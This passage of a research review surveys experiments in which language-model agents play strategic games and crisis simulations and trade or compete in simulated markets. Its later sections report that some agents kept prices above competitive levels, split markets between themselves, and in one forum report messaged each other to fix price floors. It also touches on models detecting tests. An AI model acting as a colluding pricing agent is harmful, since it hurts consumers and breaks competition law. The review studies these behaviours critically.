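| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | The same choice is best for everyone | 28 | 100% |

The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases. Not all of the other cases reflect reckless choices, since defection is the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In the battle of the sexes, two copies of a model fail to match if both insist on their own preference or both give way. They averaged 47%, slightly below the 50% expected if each chose at random.

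Some models also had extreme policies that the averages don't show. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome in 98% of scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Each model was nearly uniform across scenarios, but Claude was at the opposite end of the range from the other two, as in population B in the first example of this report. When different models played each other, results were 6 points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

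The scenarios have limits as a measure of safety. GPT-5.1 matched, wrote and scored them, so the same mistake could have affected all three steps. Two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed on 26, which suggests that the game types are recognisable. The payoffs also cover only the two players, although many of the risks in the catalogue would mainly harm other people.

### Whether a described catastrophe counts as real

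Describing danger in a story can make models more cooperative, and adding explicit payoffs can weaken this effect. When Cobben and colleagues gave models only the payoffs from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, they chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. With the stories and no numbers, both copies cooperated in 47% of cases. Adding numbers to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

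This doesn't show that the models believed the stories. A model may cooperate because people usually approve of cooperation in such a story. The researchers had another model read the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average and in no more than 2% for any model. But this check can only detect a suspicion that a model writes down.

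The question matters more for the nuclear crises, where the states were called Alpha and Beta. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they reason about them abstractly and lack human fear. They may also have treated the crisis as a game in which nobody dies. He did not test either explanation. The experts in the Taiwan wargame also knew that their crisis was fictional, so people and models playing the same game are at least in a similar position.

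### Changes to the rules that helped or backfired

Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with five arrangements added to the scenarios one at a time: messages before the choice, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five raised the average share of best joint outcomes from its starting level of 62%. Binding contracts raised it the least, by 3 percentage points, and the mediator raised it the most, by 31.

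In chicken, however, messages and contracts made the worst outcome far more common. Both players refused to give way in 6% of cases with no arrangement, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A player that expects the other to give way does best by pressing ahead. If two copies of a model receive the same assurance and reason the same way, both press ahead and collide.

A mediator can avoid this by giving the two players compatible recommendations. But the mediator's large effect may partly reflect the models' tendency to follow a trusted adviser. The arrangements also existed only as descriptions in the prompt, so the results don't show whether anyone could build a mediator that real rivals would trust.

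### Developers, regulators and users

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) studied a game with three roles. A user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator whether to enforce them. Copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now old, played all three roles.

The payoffs explain the prediction. A trusting user gives the developer and the regulator 4 points each. The developer loses 0.5 points by complying and 1.5 by breaking rules that are enforced. It therefore does better to comply if the regulator enforces the rules and to break them if it doesn't. The regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 points by enforcing the rules and another 0.5 by punishing a developer, so it gains from catching one only if the reward is larger than these losses combined. In an earlier evolutionary model with the same payoffs,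 the usual result was that users trusted, developers broke the rules and regulators did nothing.

GPT-4o played quite differently. As the user, it mostly refused to trust. As the developer, it sometimes complied, and as the regulator, it enforced the rules more often as the reward for catching offenders rose. In half of the settings, even an unsafe product gave the user 0.8 points, while refusing gave 0, so refusing was never the best choice (own calculation). GPT-4o still often refused in these settings when enforcement was expensive.

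In another version, users could see the regulator's reputation and trusted only if it enforced the rules. This should help everyone when enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff only slightly, because the regulator then earns 3.5 points by enforcing and nothing by being lenient, and the developer does best by complying (own calculation). Conditional trust promoted enforcement and safe development in single-round games with GPT-4o, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large.

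Buscemi and colleagues describe the models as generally more pessimistic than the theory predicts. They suggest that GPT-4o combined the payoffs with what it had learned about real users, companies and regulators, many of whom are wary of AI or of one another. They did not test this directly. A direct test could keep the payoffs but replace the three roles with neutral labels. A model that had relied on its knowledge of the real world should then play differently.

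## Laboratory markets where models can be compared with people

Few of the crisis games had human players, but economists have run market experiments with people for decades. Several teams have now put language models in the same markets.

### Trading an asset with a known value

An asset's fundamental value is what its future payments are worth. In a bubble, the price rises far above that value, often because buyers expect to resell at an even higher price.

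Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a market in which the fundamental value is easy to calculate. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share's fundamental value is 14 throughout.

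The researchers ran 19 markets with 342 people in total, and three markets with 20 copies of each of six models. The last column shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 0.9 |
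| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 18.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 | 5.1 |

All six models stayed much closer to the fundamental value than people did, although Mistral Large, Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 formed mild bubbles. The figures for GPT-3.5 conflict, because the published average and spread of its prices imply a distance from the fundamental value of only about 2.6 (own calculation). People had only 20 seconds to enter their orders in each period.

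Henning and colleagues report that the models' final portfolios clustered more tightly than people's, and interpret this as a sign of less varied strategies. They give no human variance for comparison, and the stable prices could explain the clustering. A trader who buys and sells only at 14 can expect to finish with about 674 units, however many trades they make (own calculation). Very different strategies would therefore produce similar portfolios in a market without a bubble.

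Later work shows that not all language models produce stable prices. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a 20-period version with fourteen models. The typical distance of prices from 14 was almost zero for DeepSeek V3 but more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the same family as Llama 3.1 70B.

Across models, agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue. Prompts that discouraged such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

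### Forecasts that move the price

In a 2009 experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues, groups of six people forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. Their average forecast also determined the price, apart from a small random change:

- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)
- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

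If all six people forecast 70, the price is about 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. A shared mistake almost comes true in the first market, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise, but moves the price the opposite way in the second, as when farmers expect a high price, grow too much and push the price down. In both markets, 60 is the only shared forecast that comes true exactly.

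People usually reached 60 within about ten rounds with negative feedback. With positive feedback, prices swung widely and often failed to settle.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2024, so the results describe older models. Every agent saw the full price history, but the researchers varied its memory, meaning how many of its own earlier answers it could see.

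When GPT-4 had a memory of one answer, prices did not settle in either market. When it had a memory of three or more, prices settled within about 15 rounds under negative feedback and at a level slightly above 60 under positive feedback. With GPT-3.5, prices took about 25 rounds to settle under negative feedback and went through long swings under positive feedback.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recommend a memory of at least three answers and a high temperature to reproduce the broad human pattern. The evidence for memory is stronger because, with enough memory, GPT-4 resembled people under negative feedback even at a temperature of 0.3.

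To compare strategies, the researchers estimated how much each forecaster relied on the last price, their own last forecast, the value of 60 and the recent trend. Both people and models followed trends only under positive feedback, but people's strategies were more varied. Under positive feedback, one group of people started from the last price and added the trend, which no distinct group of models did. Another group of people adjusted their forecasts more gradually.

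Some of the variety among the models was also noise. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long rise stopped when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, although it still predicted a further increase in its written reasoning.

### Bubbles in markets of one model and of several

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models in another positive-feedback market. Six agents again forecast prices for 50 rounds, but this time two periods ahead. The fundamental value was again 60, which agents could work out from a dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

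People formed bubbles in five of six earlier markets. When all six agents used the same model, ten models never formed a bubble and four always did. The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, formed bubbles in 40% of its markets.

This looks like much less variety than among people, but some of the samples are small. o3 and o3-mini played six markets, and a group with a five-in-six chance of a bubble in each market would produce one in all six about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-14B, which formed a bubble in all 20 of its markets. At the human rate, that would happen only about 3% of the time (own calculations).

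The researchers then put six models in one market. Two of them always formed bubbles when playing copies of themselves, and the other four never did. The mixed market formed a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Mixing models therefore made the outcome less predictable and did not reliably prevent bubbles.

One reason is that agents adapted to each other. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in a market of its own copies. When it joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon began to predict the trend they were following. It earned more than they did but made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously in the same position and made the swings smaller, although it earned less. This difference would not have appeared in a market of copies, since both models stay at or near 60 there.

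### Double auctions

A double auction lets buyers and sellers make offers at the same time, as on most stock exchanges. Suppose there are four traders, each with a private limit:

- Buyer A will pay up to $3.00.
- Buyer B will pay up to $1.75.
- Seller C will accept $1.00 or more.
- Seller D will accept $2.25 or more.

At a price of $2.00, only A wants to buy and only C wants to sell. Their trade creates a total gain of $2.00, the most this market can produce. If A buys from D and B buys from C instead, there are two trades but the total gain is only $1.50, an efficiency of 75%.

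No trader knows the others' limits, so they must find the right price through their offers. Suppose A bids $1.60 and C asks $2.40. Each can accept the other's offer or make a slightly better one. If both improve their offers by a cent at a time, they need about 80 turns to meet. If the round ends before then, neither earns anything.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. They ran ten markets per model, each with five rounds of up to 300 turns. Dispersion in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

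| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 83% | 72% |

None of the models reached the equilibrium, and only the smallest, GPT-5.4 Mini, clearly moved towards it. The human figures come from a single group, so they don't show how much human markets vary.

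The models lost gains in different ways. GPT-5.4 Mini made enough trades, so its losses came at least partly from matches between the wrong traders, as in the second outcome of the four-trader example. GPT-5.4 made too few trades because its agents mostly improved their offers by one cent and waited until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents accepted offers more readily, on average when the gap was about 50 cents.

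The limit of 300 turns may explain much of GPT-5.4's result. If a gap of $1 opened before every trade, closing it a cent at a time would take about 100 turns, which leaves room for only three trades (own calculation). GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades. The prompt mentioned a limit on orders but didn't specify it. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might produce more trades but argue that a slow market is less efficient in the meantime.

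Buyers and sellers also behaved differently, even when they were copies of the same model and the market treated both sides equally. Over 90% of the improved offers from GPT-5.4 Mini's sellers changed the price by one cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Its sellers also submitted about three times as many orders as its buyers.

These findings also complicate the study of price-setting sellers, because prices above the competitive level may come from slow convergence and not from collusion.

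### Bargaining with similar gains but different styles

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, three times each, and kept any increase in the value of their chips.

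The researchers repeated the 144 human games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs built for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' private values, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and updates the probabilities whenever a player accepts or refuses a trade. Every group contained only one type of player.

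The first three result columns show total gains as a share of the highest possible total. The last two describe accepted proposals in the three-colour game.

| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
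| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's total gains were not significantly different from people's, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's were lower. People usually proposed to swap roughly equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o offered more chips than it requested and kept less of the gain for itself. The Bayesian agents asked for much more, and other players often refused. The agents could risk refusals because, unlike in the ultimatum game, a refusal didn't end the bargaining.

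Such different styles can produce similar totals because the price of a trade affects only how the two players split the gain. Suppose a seller values blue chips at 20 cents each, a buyer values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the buyer pays five green chips for five blue ones, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer $2.00. If the buyer pays eight, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer 50 cents. The total gain is $3.50 in both cases (own calculation).

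A generous policy therefore reduces a player's payoff only a little when all the players are copies, because each copy also receives generous offers. It could reduce it a lot against a Bayesian agent, but the study had no mixed groups.

In accepted proposals with three colours, the proposer's gain varied less for GPT-4o than for people, with a standard deviation of $0.84 compared with $1.32. But the ratio of chips offered to chips requested varied more for GPT-4o, with a standard deviation of 0.95 compared with 0.39 for people. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made far more uniform offers, about 90% of which were one chip for one chip.

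### Why similar traders steadied one market and stalled another

Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept an asset's price at its fundamental value, while copies of GPT-5.4 failed to bring a double auction to equilibrium. No study directly tested why the results differed, so the following explanation is an interpretation based on the rules.

The asset market's instructions gave every trader the same buyback price of 14, so copies that relied on it would agree from the start. In the double auction, traders knew only their own limits and had to find the equilibrium price through bids and asks. But a common starting point can't be the whole explanation, because some models in Ouyang and Sui's markets formed bubbles despite the same buyback price.

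Not trading also has different consequences in the two markets. In the asset market, a trader who never trades loses nothing on average when the price is 14, and a market full of cautious traders looks stable. In the double auction, a buyer and seller who could both gain from trading lose that whole gain if they never trade.

The two markets also form prices differently. The asset market collects all orders and sets one price for the period, so no trader has to decide when to stop negotiating. In the double auction, a trade happens only when someone accepts the other side's offer. If every copy of a model waits for a slightly better price, this delays trades, and adding a less patient trader might help the market more than adding another copy.

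The two experiments used different checkpoints, so differences between the models could also explain the results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could put one checkpoint in both markets and then change one rule at a time. They could remove the stated buyback price from the asset market, for example, or collect all the orders in Smith's market and set a single price.

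## Price and quantity competition between firms' agents

A firm's agent can compete by setting a price (Bertrand competition) or by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). For simple markets of either kind, economists can calculate the price that independent sellers would reach, so researchers can measure how far language models' prices exceed it.

### Price competition

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them 0.10 per unit. Customers buy 1,000 units per period from the cheaper firm, or 500 from each if the prices are equal, but nobody pays more than 0.36. The firms choose among 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart.

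If both firms charge 0.36, each earns 130 points. A firm that cuts its price by one step takes the whole market and earns 247. Its rival then has the same reason to cut, and undercutting increases a firm's earnings until both charge 0.126. At that price, a firm earns 13 points whether it shares the market or undercuts. The Nash prices are therefore 0.126, 0.113 and 0.100, all close to cost.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used this market for most of their experiments. They also used one in which the products differ, so some customers stay with the more expensive seller. In that second market, each unit costs the seller 1.00, the Nash price is about 1.47, and the firms' joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.93.

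Repetition can make a high price stable. Suppose both firms charge 0.36, and each expects the other to answer a price cut by dropping to 0.126. A firm that cuts its price gains 117 points once, then loses exactly 117 in a single period at 0.126 (own calculation), so any longer punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. But low prices and many levels in between can also last in a repeated game, so theory doesn't predict which price two agents will reach.

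### Quantity competition

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms produce x₁ and x₂ units at no cost, and the price is 15 − x₁ − x₂.

- Competitive outcome: firms that take the price as given expand until it falls to their cost, which is zero. Together they produce 15 units.
- Nash equilibrium: firm 1 earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Setting the derivative to zero gives its best reply, x₁ = (15 − x₂)/2. The same holds for firm 2, and both conditions are met only when each produces 5.
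- Joint monopoly: if the firms acted as one, they would earn X(15 − X) from a total of X units. This is highest at X = 7.5, or 3.75 each.

The table shows the results. We calculated consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| Outcome | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 112.5 |
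| Nash | 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Joint monopoly | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

Under joint monopoly, each firm has an incentive to produce more. If one firm keeps to 3.75 units, the other does best by producing 5.625, which raises its profit to 31.6 and lowers its partner's to 21.1.

### Four things that a high price can mean

Reports of "collusion" between language models often mix up four different things.

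- An extreme price is a single price at or near the limit, such as 0.36. A firm that charges it while its rival charges less sells nothing, so it may be a mistake or an experiment.
- A stable high price lasts for many periods. The firms may fear retaliation, but they may also learn slowly or never try anything lower.
- Similar pricing without contact occurs when firms arrive at the same price independently, for example because they use the same model. The shared price can be low as well as high.
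- An agreement is an exchange of messages in which firms settle on a price or on who sells what. Firms can also break an agreement, so it doesn't guarantee high prices.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how firms would react to being undercut, which prices alone can't show. Two agents form a cartel only if, when one undercuts their shared high price, the other responds with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Earlier work on language models had mostly inferred such punishment from correlations between firms' prices or from the agents' written plans.

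### One model at both ends of the price range

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first paper to show language models setting supracompetitive prices. The agents sold differentiated products and kept prices above the Nash level, although they were not told to collude and could not communicate.

Bichler and colleagues rebuilt this set-up with Gemini 3 Flash and compared it with four other set-ups. In their codes, P means the model names a price, and D means it gives a probability distribution over the 21 prices. R means a raw record of past periods, S a summary, and the number is how many periods pass between decisions.

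| Set-up | Model's answer | Past periods shown | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 | One price | Full record of 100 | Maximise long-run profit |
| P-S-1 | One price | Summary of 100 | Maximise long-run profit |
| D-S-1 | Probabilities | Summary of 100 | Maximise long-run profit |
| D-S-25 | Probabilities | Summary of 75 | Neutral |
| D-S-50 | Probabilities | Summary of 150 | Maximise long-run profit |

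The same checkpoint produced prices at opposite ends of the range. When two P-R-1 agents sold identical products, consumers kept 15% of the gains from trade, which implies an average price of about 0.32. With two D-S-25 or two D-S-50 agents, consumers kept 95%, which implies a price of about 0.11, close to cost (own calculations).

To find out why, the researchers changed parts of the P-R-1 set-up in the market with differentiated products and ran each version five times. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the joint-profit price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left the scaled price near 1. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved it. With all the features of D-S-50, the scaled price fell to 0.13.

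The information given to the model therefore seems to have mattered more than the form of its answer. Individual runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

The agents' written notes changed as well. About 94% of P-R-1's notes mentioned strategy toward the rival, such as undercutting it or avoiding a price war, compared with 34% of D-S-25's. D-S-25 wrote mostly about which of its own prices had led to sales. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes only as clues, because a model's explanation may not match how it chose its price.

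### Undercutting slower programs

A firm that adopts a language model may face rivals that use older pricing software. Many standard programs try different prices and gradually favour those that have earned the most. Bichler and colleagues paired seven such programs in every combination, and prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. But programs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 640,000 periods to reach that level.

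D-S-25 profited from this slow learning. Against each of four standard programs, it earned 71% to 72% of total profit over 2,000 periods, with ten runs per opponent. It charged the lower price in 57% to 60% of the last 200 periods. A firm could therefore have a reason to adopt such an agent even if the agent lowers prices.

Bichler and colleagues could imitate D-S-25 with a simple rule that scores each price:

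score = recent profit − failure penalty − β × steps above the current main price

The rule favours high-scoring prices, keeps part of its previous distribution and occasionally tries slightly higher prices. It reproduced D-S-25's final price with an average error of 0.020, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. The failure penalty was almost zero. D-S-25 drifted towards low prices mainly because it was cautious about raising its price.

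P-R-1's results depended more on the opponent. Each row of the table describes a single run.

| Opponent | Periods | P-R-1's share of profit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, which learns from its own profits | 300 | 63% | Exp3 kept trying prices across the whole range |
| Coin betting, which also uses the rival's prices | 300 | 29% | It undercut P-R-1 for 200 periods, then both prices fell |
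| A rule that undercuts the rival's last price | 86 | 84% | P-R-1 exploited the predictable pattern |
| A rule that raises its price after a sale and cuts it after none | 100 | 50% | Both reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there |

The last run shows how a stable high price can arise without an agreement. P-R-1 matched its opponent's price from the third period on. Each tie counted as a sale, so the rule-based opponent raised its price, and P-R-1 followed.

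P-R-1 could have earned more by keeping its price one step below the limit. The firm following the rule would then have alternated between losing all its customers and matching P-R-1's price, and P-R-1 would have averaged about 185 points per period instead of 130 (own calculation).

### What happens when the agents differ

Bichler and colleagues tested whether mixing different agents lowers prices, as it should if high prices depend on both sellers using the same set-up. The sellers offered identical products, for which the incentive to undercut is strongest. Each row of the table shows averages over the last 100 periods of a single 300-period run.

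| Sellers | Rivals' prices | Market price | Highest profit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 and D-S-1 | Visible | 0.36 | D-S-1, 66% |
| P-R-1 and D-S-1 | Hidden from D-S-1 | 0.26 | D-S-1, 71% |
| P-R-1 and P-S-1 | Visible | 0.28 | P-S-1, 86% |
| P-R-1 and P-S-1 | Hidden from P-S-1 | 0.25 | P-R-1, 75% |
| One P-R-1 and two D-S-1 | Visible | 0.11–0.12 | P-R-1, 89% |
| One P-R-1 and two D-S-1 | Hidden | 0.11–0.12 | P-R-1, 100% |

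Prices stayed high in all four two-firm mixtures, but the sellers no longer shared the profit equally. In the first run, P-R-1 charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. D-S-1 matched that price in two thirds of them and undercut it by one step in the rest, taking every customer when it did. P-R-1 did not retaliate, so the stable high price was not the result of a cartel enforced by punishment.

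When D-S-1 couldn't see P-R-1's prices, it still learned from its own sales that high prices worked. P-R-1 sometimes cut its price to win customers back, then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", because one agent keeps the price high and another, or sometimes the same one, profits by pricing below it.

Prices fell to near cost in the three-firm mixtures and in a market of two P-R-1 agents and one D-S-1 agent. But a third seller did not always have this effect, since three P-R-1 agents averaged 0.26 and four settled at 0.36.

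The division of profit also depended on the checkpoint and its reasoning level. When GPT-5.6 Terra played both P-R-1 and P-S-1 without extended reasoning, both charged 0.36 almost constantly and split the profit. With a medium level of reasoning, the price was similar, at 0.34, but P-R-1 took 96% of the profit. With Gemini 3 Flash, P-S-1 had taken most of the profit.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing agents. The study varied how much the agents cared about future profits, how much data they had, and how large their models were.

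| Sellers | Price above Nash |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data and one with less | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data reduced the high prices, while a moderate difference in model size had little effect. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, prevented lasting coordination. According to the study, this is because a Q-learning program can't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation.

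The two studies varied different things, so their results don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that diversity lowers prices when it adds a seller that keeps undercutting, but not when one agent tolerates the undercutting and continues to charge a high price. Bichler and colleagues ran each mixture only once, so repeated runs could change this conclusion.

### Quantity-setting models and firms that respond optimally

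*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studies a Cournot market in which firms also choose how much to invest in lowering their costs. It uses three types of firm: GPT-4, a firm that always makes the Nash choices, and a best-response firm that calculates the most profitable reply to the others' last production.

| Market | Runs | Price relative to Nash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a best-response firm | 3 | 100% to 101% |
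| Two copies of GPT-4 | 9 | 110% to over 180% |
| Five copies of GPT-4 | 3 | 112% to 132% |
| Five firms, the two largest best-response | 3 | Close to 100% |

GPT-4 reached the Nash production and investment levels against the fixed Nash firm in all three runs, after an average of 30 periods. It produced as little as half the Nash quantity against a copy of itself. According to the abstract, prices rose up to 200% above the Nash level, which would be three times the Nash price, but the results describe prices of around 200% of that level, or twice the Nash price.

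In the five-firm market, starting shares ranged from 5% to 35%. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its Nash profit. A single checkpoint therefore followed different policies depending on the firm's size.

The Cournot duopoly above shows why best-response firms bring prices down. If a model restricts its output to 3.75 units, a best-response firm expands to 5.625 and takes most of the profit, so the model gains nothing by holding back. Replacing only the largest of the five firms with a best-response firm lowered prices part of the way to the Nash equilibrium level, and replacing the two largest, which together held 60% of the market, brought prices close to that level.

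Deshpande and Jacobson attribute the high prices to deliberate coordination, not poor optimisation. They show that the copies almost always had the right investment level, and that two best-response firms starting from any observed position would have reached the Nash equilibrium within a few steps.

But this second test shows only that a different rule would have worked. A model that copes with a steady rival may still struggle when its rival is also experimenting. The study did not test whether either copy would punish an increase in output. The deliberate explanation is plausible but unproven.

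### When models cooperate on quantities

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro a game with the same payoffs as the duopoly above. In one run, both agents started at the Nash quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75, the joint-monopoly quantity. The other followed, and both were at 3.75 by round five.

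The researchers then made one firm produce 5.625 units, the most profitable way to break the arrangement. The model raised its own output to 5.0, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its immediate profit (own calculation). When the other firm cut back to 2.5, the model returned to 3.75. This is direct evidence that the model reacted to cheating, though mildly and briefly. Near the end of the game, the agents stopped limiting their output.

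The agents' tendency to cooperate depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round alone moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told simply to maximise profit over many rounds changed their quantities slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for a related bidding game. It told agents to aim for low bids, match cooperative opponents and punish those who exploited them. Cooperation after such a prompt shows that the model can follow the strategy, but not that it would choose it unprompted.

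When one firm valued production only slightly more than the other, the agents still acted alike, but above a certain difference they switched abruptly to their individual best replies. In games with more than two agents, cooperation also failed if the agents could see only the total quantity and not each rival's choice, even though they needed only the total to calculate their payoffs.

### Dividing two products between two firms

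When a market has two products, firms can avoid competing by each selling a different one. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a Cournot market, and a later version added GPT-4.1 and other newer models. In the main setup, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the product that cost less to make was different for each firm. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity.

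| Outcome | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus, relative to Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both firms sell both products | 63.3 | 1,444 | 100% |
| Complete division at monopoly output | 70 | 1,800 | 67% |

We calculate from the game's rules that a firm that re-entered its rival's market could earn 200 extra for one round, but would lose 356 per round if its rival then returned to Nash competition.

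In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 73% of the Nash level. GPT-4.1 also produced significantly more concentrated markets and lower consumer surplus than the Nash equilibrium at three temperatures, with five runs for each temperature and cost setting. It makes sense for a firm to specialise in the product it can make more cheaply, but the higher-cost firm would still have 36% of each market at the Nash equilibrium (own calculation). The firms also divided the market in a run where the costs differed by only 1.

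Many of the six models divided the market by specialising, but only a few reduced production enough to hurt consumers. The prompt may have encouraged this division, because it stated that making little or none of a product could be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high".

Lin and colleagues argue that the firms stayed out of each other's markets because they expected retaliation. One agent's notes mention that risk, but another agent planned to return to a product it had given up. The researchers did not test the explanation by forcing a firm to re-enter a market and observing the response. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same setting to test ways of governing such agents. It also cites earlier work in which apparent collusion between simpler learning programs could result from too little exploration.

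### Auction agents that could send messages

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum report, gives the clearest examples of agreement. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, so a seller gained from a higher ask as long as it still found a buyer. The agents could also send messages, but the instructions did not suggest what to discuss.

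Agents from every developer tested used the messages to coordinate. Sellers proposed minimum prices, asked one another not to undercut, and sometimes took turns getting the best trade. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had raised the clearing price from 66 to 83.

OpenAI's o3 rated the games for illegal conduct on a scale up to 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The models differed widely, but their exact ranking is weak evidence because o3 was also one of the tested models and the report doesn't give the number of games each model played. The report also doesn't compare prices with those in games without messages.

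Some examples are also ambiguous. When the sellers couldn't talk to one another, some agreed on bids and asks with a buyer. Unlike a pact between competing sellers, negotiating a price with a buyer is a normal part of trading, but some of these deals were meant to exclude other sellers. The prompt also told the agents that other systems handled risk checks. The report proposes a test with an explicit ban on price coordination but has no results for it.

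### Objections and what newer studies answer

Most of these markets have few sellers. High prices should be harder to maintain with more sellers, but the results are mixed. Patient agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* charged almost the Nash price with five sellers, while GPT-4 stayed at least 12% above the Nash price in a five-firm Cournot market, and the four P-R-1 agents reached the highest possible price. None of the markets studied resembles a marketplace with dozens of sellers.

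Customer demand is also simple and predictable. Bichler and colleagues partly address this limitation, since P-R-1 charged high prices in two quite different demand systems. But their markets leave out stock shortages, product searches and the many products a real shop sells. These features could make a rival's price cut harder to notice or give the agents other ways to compete.

Prompt wording is a stronger objection, because P-R-1's prompt emphasised long-run profit and warned against actions that would undermine it. But D-S-50 had essentially the same goal and still moved to low prices, so the prompt alone isn't enough to produce high prices. The results don't show whether P-R-1 would charge as much with a neutral prompt.

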